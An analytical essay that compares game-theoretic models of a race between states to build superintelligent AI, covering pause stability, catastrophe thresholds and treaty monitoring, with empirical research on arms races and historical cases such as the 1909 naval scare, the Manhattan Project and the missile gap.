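*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a simpler model of a race to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If either side does, everyone is doomed with probability q, and otherwise the winner gains as much as the loser loses. A side expects to gain by building alone if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be.

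In this model, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes a threshold that depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Some opponents of a treaty say that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above one half, which is roughly true in the model if doom is only as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because the threshold is for a leader whose rival is not building.

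*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) began with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike made the competition worse. Cooperation became possible once Root included the cumulative risk of misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

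*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for a pause to make sense. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses gives up speed for maximum safety, and if it still wins, there is no catastrophe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. This figure is based on expert surveys, whose uncertainty the researchers acknowledge. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. The parameter σ measures how uncertain the technology is, and therefore how much chance the weaker state has of winning.

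In an example with two equally capable states, W = 1 (so defeat is worth nothing) and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins with probability 0.82, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is above about 1.6, this is less than 0.5 and a mutual pause is stable.

A state whose rival is racing expects a payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C if it races too. If it pauses, it has a 0.18 chance of winning safely and a 0.82 chance that the rival wins, so its expected payoff is 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C. Pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9. Either a mutual pause or a mutual race can therefore persist when C is between 1.6 and 8.9.

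The two thresholds are far apart because a state's choice affects the risk much more when its rival pauses than when its rival races. If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 per cent. If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds in other situations:

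| Situation | Only a mutual race is stable if C is below | Only a mutual pause is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, defeat less costly (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state has a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice | 2.8 | 4.3 |

A modest lead makes the weaker state more tempted to race, so a mutual pause is possible only at a higher C. But the leader has less to lose by pausing, so a lower C is enough to rule out a mutual race. If the leader's chance of winning is 95 per cent, it pauses whatever its rival does, and the weaker state races to overtake it if C is below 3.9.

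Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that a catastrophe could not be worse than a safe victory was good. Roussel and colleagues dropped that limit, which made a mutual pause a possible outcome. They also argue that states see AI as increasingly dangerous, so a pause may be closer than people assume, but this is an empirical claim that the algebra cannot support. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

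If C is between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause, as in any stag hunt. With C = 4 in the original case, a state should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above 0.31.

### Why Tan finds that catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker conclusion: a shared catastrophe does not restrain the race however large it is. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and its owner gains V, and otherwise both players suffer damage D. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first and the player that follows expect

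first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The damage, D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I. For example, let V = 10, I = 1 and π = 0.5. If D is 100, the first player expects −46 and the follower −50. If D is 1,000, they expect −496 and −500, so being first is better by 4 in both cases.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations in which players deploy even though they expect a loss. With D = 100, deploying first is better than following if V is above 2, but players can expect a gain from deploying only if V is above 102. Raising D to 1,000 raises the second threshold to 1,002 and leaves the first at 2, so a greater danger widens the region.

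This conflicts less with the RAND model than it first appears. Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. In the RAND model, c also cancels if the rival is racing, and matters only if the rival is holding back, a case that Tan's comparison leaves out. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while Tan's model concerns a race already under way.

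The size of the catastrophe, D, affects a state's decision only if the state's own choice changes the risk. If the rival is about to deploy an equally unsafe system, holding back does not reduce the risk, so D is irrelevant. If the rival would wait, deploying raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to one half in the example, and D counts in full. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where waiting preserves the peace, so greater destruction discourages a first strike. Whether AI resembles that case depends on what the rival would do, which is an empirical question outside the model.

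The damage also affects the decision if one system is safer than the other. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. By deploying first, it reduces the expected damage by 0.2 × D, or 20 if D is 100. Tan calls this a "saviour premium", so the governments most afraid of a catastrophe may hurry the most. By the same formula, a government that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to let the rival win, though few governments are likely to think so.

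Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One alternative is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice the damage from a global catastrophe, which Tan concedes is impossible. Another alternative is a treaty that shares the winner's gains. In the example with D = 100, the loser would need to receive 49.5 per cent of those gains.

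Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader who learns that a rival is years from being able to deploy can go back to weighing the danger, but a weaker side that learns its rival has almost finished may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

### How long a pause could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examined the claim that cheats could win too quickly. In the main example, one country leads another by six months, and the two agree to a three-year pause in making AI more capable. Each country's computing power still doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause catches up faster.

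A follower that cheated from the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer of these left to use as the gap closes. If it started cheating a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

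Gan combined these times with assumed payoffs. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before it pays for monitoring, a race is worth 1, and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. If the rival detects the cheating in time, it resumes its own programme and the cheat gets only the 1. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. (A cheat would still succeed about two times in three, so a government that wanted protection as well as deterrence would need much better monitoring.)

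Achieving the same chance of detection in less time requires more monitoring. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost that Gan assumes, 1.5 covers enough monitoring only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. After month 18.9, the follower needs less time than that, so the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

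| Conditions | Last month in which the agreement is sustainable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |

Close rivals have less time for an agreement. At the start, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. Between two countries equal in capability and computing power, a pause could last 12.4 months if winning required a 12-month lead, but could not begin if a six-month lead were enough. These results support Aschenbrenner's view that agreements are least stable when the race is tight.

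Fear of catastrophe does not always make an agreement to pause easier to sustain. Gan's main payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario behind the simulations assumes 80 per cent. In that scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably end in disaster, and a follower that knew this could cheat without fear of a response. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat to restart believable. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement is sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

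The model's figures in months are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The monitoring cost is also an assumption, and it covers only resources, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The downward trend in catch-up time is more robust than any date because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow, so a treaty that also froze the supply of computing power would stop the response time from shrinking.

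### Signals of good intentions

If trust decides whether rivals race, governments have reason to signal their intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this promise restraint, though it does not require slower development. Without such reassurance, a rival might attack before the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

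The border withdrawal described earlier worked as a signal because expansionist states were less willing to make it. With AI, aggressive states may be more willing than peaceful ones to make sacrifices. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a peaceful American government but 30 to an aggressive one, which would also gain the chance to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive government would then copy any sacrifice that a peaceful one was willing to make, so the sacrifice would not show that a government was peaceful.

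A deposit that the United States lost only if it broke its promise would be more convincing, because a peaceful government would expect to get it back. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous. Patell and Guest add that intentions may change. Elections replace leaders, and a leader who sincerely promises moderation today may think differently once domination is possible.

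The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking much of the country's computing power.

Reassuring rivals is hardest if they are certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest think that real governments will be much less sure, both that such an advantage is possible and that the United States would abuse it. Several weak signals together might then lower a rival's fear enough to prevent an attack.

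### What the modellers leave out

Most of the modellers acknowledge their simplifications. Abraham and colleagues say that differing perceptions, private information, unequal payoffs and additional countries, among other things, could change their results. They also note that a follower might benefit from learning from the leader, which would weaken the reason to race. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity and leave each state's beliefs about it to future work. Gan assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. In a real pause, a false alarm could lead one country to restart its programme, and the other might reasonably take that as cheating.

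The models also mostly leave out politics within states. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, and Gan does not model the decisions of companies and governments together. In the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, the author claims only that an agreement is possible in game-theoretic terms, and sets aside "messy politics".

Roussel and colleagues point out that an American ruling party is also playing a game to stay in power, with a presidential election every four years, and that this may favour choices that go against the country's long-term interests. In the RAND example, mutual restraint is stable when the shared cost, c, is 3. But a leader who gives this cost half weight, because most of the harm would come after they leave office, will act as if c were 1.5. That is below the dividing line of 1.6, so the leader will race even if the rival is certain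 to hold back.

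## Statistical studies of arms races

In most models of arms races, each government adjusts its arms in response to its rival's. Researchers have tested whether governments do this by comparing rivals' military budgets over many years. They have found much less evidence of such reactions than the term "arms race" suggests, even for the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Richardson's equations

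Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for two countries with arms levels x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms level changes. The first term on the right is the reaction, which adds arms in proportion to what the rival has. The second is fatigue, which slows growth because existing arms are a burden. The last is grievance, a constant push to arm that would continue even if the rival had no arms.

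Suppose two countries each have a grievance of 10, and country A starts with an arms level of 20 and country B with 40. If reaction is 0.2 and fatigue is 0.4, A's arms change in the first year by 0.2 × 40 − 0.4 × 20 + 10 = 10, and B's change by 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 + 10 = −2. The table compares this race with one in which reaction is 0.4 and fatigue is 0.2.

| Year | A, weak reaction | B, weak reaction | A, strong reaction | B, strong reaction |
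|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 38 | 42 | 50 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 41.6 | 42.1 | 115.6 | 116.1 |

With the weak reaction, both countries level off at 50. With the strong reaction, they keep arming faster and faster. In general, the race is stable if ab is greater than kl, meaning fatigue outweighs reaction. Richardson suggested that an unstable race could lead to war, though in principle it could also end in bankruptcy.

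Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in them have no goals, make no forecasts and, as Fearon (2011) notes, make no choices. The equations are therefore not a theory of rational choice, but they might still predict how rational governments behave. The economist Michael Intriligator derived similar equations in 1975 from the best strategies for fighting a nuclear war. In Fearon's model, two states choose when to build arms and when to attack. They may arm until neither could gain enough from a sudden further build-up to make attacking worthwhile. Their arms levels would rise and then level off, much as in Richardson's stable race.

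*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) extends Richardson's equations by adding the effects of propaganda and a time lag, so that each country responds to the arms its rival had some time ago.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. The spending grew exponentially, which he took as support, though he noted that other wars had not followed arms races. But exponential growth is weak evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other. Suppose two countries each spend 100 and have no grievance. Every year, each adds 30 per cent of the other's budget in reaction and cuts 20 per cent of its own from fatigue. Their budgets rise to 110, 121 and 133. The budgets would be the same if each parliament ignored the other country and added 10 per cent a year. To tell the two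 explanations apart, a researcher has to find years in which one country changed its spending for reasons unrelated to its rival, and check whether the rival followed.

### Do rivals react to each other's spending?

The usual test is a regression that estimates how much a country's military spending depends on its rival's, after controlling for other influences such as the previous year's budget and the state of the economy.

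Marra (1984), in *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process*, reviewed the American research. Six studies had found no reaction to Soviet military spending, and one, by Charles Ostrom, had found a significant reaction. Marra thought the majority result puzzling, because American officials regularly named the Soviet Union as the main threat their budgets had to meet.

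*Arms Race Modeling* (Majeski and Jones, 1981) covered twelve pairs of countries that researchers commonly described as racing. In most of the pairs, the two countries' military spending was statistically independent. Richardson's equations did not fit the remaining pairs either.

*Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic* (Cusack and Ward, 1981) compared an arms race model with a domestic one for the years 1949 to 1978. The arms race model did poorly for all three countries. The US and Soviet data gave considerable support to the idea that governments used military budgets to influence political and economic conditions at home. The results depended heavily on which estimate of Soviet spending the researchers used.

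In Marra's review, the best predictor of American military spending was usually an earlier budget figure, such as the previous year's total. Fighting a war also raised spending, although most researchers left out the Korean War. Evidence on the economy's effect was inconsistent. Marra found little support for the idea that presidents time military spending to win elections, though Cusack and Ward thought that political and economic cycles might explain American spending best. Ostrom found that Democratic presidents cut the armed services' requests more than Republican presidents did, and that public hostility to military spending reduced both the requests and the sums Congress approved.

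Last year's budget can easily seem more important than it is. If a budget rises from 300 to 306, the earlier figure predicts most of the later one but does not explain the increase of 6. The 300 may also include spending on forces that the government built years before in response to its rival.

Marra therefore modelled American budgets from 1947 to 1980 as a series of four decisions, made by the armed services, the president, Congress and the Defense Department. The decision-makers in this model had bounded rationality and attended to a few signals in order of importance. They did react to Soviet behaviour, as well as to domestic politics and the economy. *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (Ostrom and Marra, 1986) used a new estimate of Soviet spending and also found a reaction, which accounted for a very large part of the American increases after 1978.

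*Defense budget interactions revisited* (Shishko, 1977), a RAND study, applied new and improved CIA figures for Soviet spending to an existing model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets. It used two statistical techniques, but neither produced estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy.

India and Pakistan provide some of the best evidence for Richardson's model. Their spending fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but Smith reports that the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. The earlier evidence is also disputed. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, cite an alternative analysis based on hostility between the two countries, in which the apparent race disappears. They add that many attempts to find an arms race between Greece and Turkey have produced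 no clear evidence.

Dunne and his co-authors also studied 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. War raised military spending, and richer countries spent more. Spending by a country's rivals had a small, statistically insignificant effect. In a sample without most members of the Cold War alliances, total spending by the countries that mattered to a state's security, friendly or hostile, had a clear positive effect on that state's own spending. Governments may have been keeping up with their neighbours' latest equipment whether or not they felt threatened.

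These results are evidence against a fixed, automatic reaction, but not necessarily against rational leaders. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) argue that the strength of a reaction is unlikely to stay constant, and that researchers can't study two rivals without considering the wider strategic situation. A government might respond strongly to its rival one year and ignore it the next because it has gained an ally or a secure nuclear force. Both decisions could be rational, but an equation with a single reaction coefficient would fit them badly.

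### Do arms races lead to war?

Other researchers have asked whether disputes are more likely to become wars if the countries involved have been in an arms race. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high result as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

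Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, could not reproduce this result. Wallace's method multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so it could count a build-up by only one side as a race. For example, rates of 30 and 3 per cent give the same product as rates of 10 and 9. Much of the evidence also came from the two world wars, which Wallace had divided into many pairs of countries. If one crisis draws several pairs into the same war, they are not independent cases. After Diehl changed the index and the coding of disputes, only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them.

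Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive relationship between races and war, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

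All three studies started from a set of disputes, so it was hard for them to test whether arms races prevent war. If a build-up deters a rival from starting a dispute, the case is missing from the data. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not disputes followed. It found that races made both disputes and wars more likely.

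Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, applied their approach to newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals. Miller counted a confrontation as a war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths, and as following a race if both sides already had a build-up under way. Miller warns that this measure of build-ups is unfinished.

| Study | Became wars after a race | Became wars without a race |
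|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

(Miller reproduces Diehl's figures as 3 of 13 and 9 of 73. The table above swaps two of the numbers, which makes them match Diehl's published percentages.)

Diehl and Sample found nearly the same rate of war after a race but reached opposite conclusions. The main difference is the number of cases. Diehl had only 12 races, and a gap as large as his would appear by chance about 30 per cent of the time if races and war were unrelated. For Sample's figures, the chance is about 3 in 10,000.

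The later studies make it hard to deny that arms races are associated with war. But roughly three quarters or more of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and 90 per cent of the wars in Miller's data began without a prior mutual build-up.

The association does not show that races cause wars either. Two countries that claim the same province may arm because of the quarrel and later fight over it, or may arm because they already expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious. With this problem in mind, Gibler and colleagues used a model that separates the causes of disputes from the causes of war, and still found races associated with both.

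The relationship may also have changed over time. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that Sample's later work found that races between major powers were associated with war only before 1945.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied the effects of military spending in 161 countries over 75 years. They found no increase in conflict in the short run. A 12 per cent rise in spending was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. This is only about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied. The likelihood fell by 3.6 per cent in democracies but rose by 0.84 per cent in autocracies.

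This contradicts the earlier studies less directly than it seems to. Benmelech and Monteiro counted any increase in spending, whether or not a rival was also arming, and the overall decline came from civil conflicts. For pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. They found a reduction only when they included indirect conflicts, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that analysis covered just 61 conflicts.

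### What spending figures leave out

Governments can hide military spending, and outsiders may disagree even about the spending they can see. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* points out that converting a budget into dollars doesn't account for the lower prices of goods and services in the Soviet Union and China. Estimates of Soviet spending that adjusted for such differences were far higher. A researcher could therefore find that the United States was reacting to a Soviet build-up when using one set of estimates but not when using another.

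More recent datasets only partly solve this problem. In 2025, Barnum and colleagues merged 76 measures of military spending and used a statistical model to fill gaps and account for measurement error, according to ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* (2026). But a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warns in Defsec's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* that states trying to meet NATO's 2025 targets may blur the distinction between military and other security spending.

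Even perfect budget figures would measure spending rather than military capability. One country may make its missiles much more accurate while its rival spends the same amount on maintaining old ones. Dunne and Smith note that researchers have concentrated on races in quantity because these are easier to estimate, although races in quality may matter more. AI competition is largely a race in quality, so comparing developers' budgets could mislead us about who is ahead or who is reacting to whom.

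Researchers also cannot tell from military budgets why countries arm. Two countries may arm at the same time because each fears a third, or because a new technology has made existing weapons obsolete. Nioutsikos and colleagues use the term "arms race" only for a mutual build-up that researchers know is driven by strategic competition.

After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottoman Empire ordered two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and a senior officer, Ioannis Metaxas, began seriously considering an attack before the Ottoman ships were ready. This resembles Fearon's example of a state that may prefer to fight before its rival grows stronger. Greece had not attacked when the First World War broke out and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. Naval budgets might show that the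 two countries were arming against each other, but not that Greek leaders had considered starting a war.

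## How leaders decided to race: evidence from the archives

Historians can compare a rational-actor explanation with the goals and beliefs that officials expressed in writing to one another while they were deciding to build weapons. They have studied three races especially closely: the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, the wartime project to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and the American missile build-up that began in the late 1950s. In all three, Britain or the United States overestimated its rival at a crucial moment.

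### The British naval scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that navies began to measure their strength by how many such ships they had. British policy was to keep a larger fleet of modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. A rational-actor account predicts that Britain would watch German shipyards, order more ships if the German fleet seemed likely to grow faster, and order no more than the evidence justified.

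In late 1908 the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, learned that German shipyards were collecting materials for ships they were not due to begin until April 1909. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, compares the fleet that British officials feared with the one that Germany built:

| | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Expected from Germany's published programme | 13 |
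| Expected if Germany had begun building early | 17 |
| Worst case | 21 |
| Actual number | 10 |

Britain expected to have 18 by then, so in the worst case it would have fallen behind Germany alone.

The reports of early orders were true. In March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German naval office, admitted that he had promised contracts for two ships months ahead of schedule. He said he wanted a better price, and that one shipyard had started early to avoid laying off workers. Neither ship entered service early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, partly because armour arrived late and the navy kept changing its designs. The British Admiralty knew a lot about the size of German shipyards and gun factories but little about these delays. Its director of intelligence thought Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, when Britain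 could build six at most.

British officials had already heard an innocent explanation for Germany's early ship orders. Philip Dumas, the naval attaché in Berlin until July 1908, recalled telling the Admiralty that August that German yards wanted work during a depression. Ten days after meeting Dumas, Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, gave the same reason in a letter to Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy. By early 1909 the Admiralty saw the orders as part of a secret plan to overtake Britain. It was treating Germany as a unitary actor with a strategy, although the shipyards' need for work partly explained the orders.

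Some historians suspect that the Admiralty invented or exaggerated the danger to get a bigger budget. Seligmann makes a good case that its leaders believed the danger was real. McKenna had strictly opposed military spending, and risked his career by changing sides. One admiral gave the same figures in a private letter to a colleague, and an internal navy handbook still described the early contracts as fact in 1913. Seligmann's preferred explanation for the error is prudence. The Admiralty stopped believing Tirpitz's assurances once he had done what he had always denied doing.

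It is prudent to prepare for the worst case, but that doesn't justify presenting it as likely. In his private letter, the admiral predicted that Germany would have 17 ships, and 21 only if it ordered early again the next year. But the list of claims that reached the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, included the claim that Germany would "probably" have 21, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page on a campaign website.

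Asquith's Liberal government had promised to cut military spending. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill led the ministers who thought four new battleships were enough, and Lloyd George dismissed the intelligence as contractors' gossip. McKenna asked for six and later eight, and the admirals on the Admiralty's board threatened to resign together. The opposition Unionists and much of the press demanded eight, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The Cabinet agreed to order four at once and four more if they proved necessary. In July it decided to build the second four as well, bringing the total to two more than McKenna had first requested.

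The first part of this arrangement looks like sound planning, since Britain could wait for better information before paying for all eight ships. But the size of the programme also depended on resignation threats and party competition, which a model of Britain as a single decision-maker leaves out. In a dissertation on 1884 to 1914, Cesario (2016) describes how senior naval officers, journalists and members of parliament worked together to promote a larger navy.

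Arms manufacturers also supplied information. H. H. Mulliner, the manager of Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the government in 1906 that the German firm Krupp was expanding its gun factories. An Admiralty official asked for confirmation from someone "unprejudiced". By then the navy already knew about the expansion from its own sources. The navy trusted Trevor Dawson of Vickers, a former naval officer, much more. In early 1909 Dawson walked across the ice outside a shipyard in Danzig and saw that work had begun on a battleship that Germany was not due to order until April. Dawson was right about the ship, but Vickers also sold guns and warships, so it stood to gain from a scare much as Mulliner's firm did.

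### Tirpitz and the German fleet

Tirpitz argued publicly that a large fleet would make Britain avoid a war with Germany and treat it with more respect. The fleet did not need to be able to defeat the British navy, he argued, only to damage it so badly that Britain would be at the mercy of other naval powers. A law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and another in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Each ship was to be replaced automatically after 25 years, which limited parliament's control over the programme.

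Tirpitz's plan could work only if Britain had other dangerous rivals and did not build enough ships to keep its lead. Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in 1909 it ordered eight dreadnoughts. A rational-actor account would predict that German leaders who wanted only security would then slow down or seek a naval agreement on terms Britain could accept. In 1912, Tirpitz instead obtained another law enlarging the fleet.

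Status helps explain Germany's naval build-up. Kaiser Wilhelm II and many of his subjects thought that a world power needed a great navy, and in 1897 the foreign minister, Bernhard von Bülow, told parliament that Germany demanded its "place in the sun". The office of the navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, ran a press bureau to promote the fleet. Krupp, which made the fleet's guns and armour, helped fund the German Navy League, a mass organisation founded in 1898. The historian Volker Berghahn argued that Tirpitz also expected the fleet to rally the middle classes behind the monarchy and against the socialists.

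With these goals, building warships could be rational even if it made Germany less safe. A treaty that confirmed Germany's second place would have offered less to a government that wanted equal status than to one that wanted protection. Bülow's speech and the propaganda campaign are evidence of these goals from years before the decisions of 1909 to 1912, so the explanation is not circular.

### The feared German bomb

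In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. If the American project was meant to keep the United States from facing a German bomb without one of its own, a rational-actor model predicts that leaders would start quickly while the danger seemed real and change the project's pace or purpose once it had passed.

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be able to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States would have any. Compton had no intelligence reports on the German programme. He assumed, roughly correctly, that German scientists knew as much as American ones, and wrongly concluded that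 they must be building a bomb. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but also self-serving, because it strengthened the case for expanding his own project.

That same month, German leaders decided against a large programme. Their scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The two governments knew the same physics but judged the difficulty differently, so each could decide reasonably and still be wrong about the other.

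The evidence against a German bomb accumulated slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's work on a bomb was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that he could not ignore it while "definite possibilities" remained. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

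In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, Allied investigators found the papers of German scientists in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific leader, later called these papers "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. But at the time Goudsmit still wanted confirmation, and Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists in spring 1945. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb. He later said his reason for being there had disappeared.

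Groves could reasonably demand strong evidence, since a mistake might have been disastrous. But investigators can almost never rule out a secret project. If any remaining possibility is enough to justify the work, nothing they could realistically find would end it. Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves and could justify almost anything.

The work also continued because its purpose had changed. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, discussed with Roosevelt how the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan rather than Germany. By late 1944 the United States had spent most of the money and was still at war with Japan. Officials also had reputations to protect. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the director of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed there would be a harsh investigation into its cost, then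 approaching two billion dollars.

A rational-actor account therefore fits the decision to continue the project if leaders wanted to defeat Japan or own a powerful new weapon, but not if they only wanted to deter Hitler. The 1943 discussion is good evidence that they had a wider goal than deterrence, because it took place well before the German threat had disappeared. It does not show that this wider goal would have been enough to start the project. Many scientists joined because of Germany and then found it easier to stay than to reconsider.

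### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have enough ICBMs to destroy the American bombers on their bases and prevent retaliation. A rational-actor account predicts that the United States would buy enough protected weapons to survive such an attack, and would plan to buy fewer if the Soviet force turned out to be small.

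The estimates in this table, except for the last row, come from a 1968 internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Later historical count | 4 missiles in 1961 |

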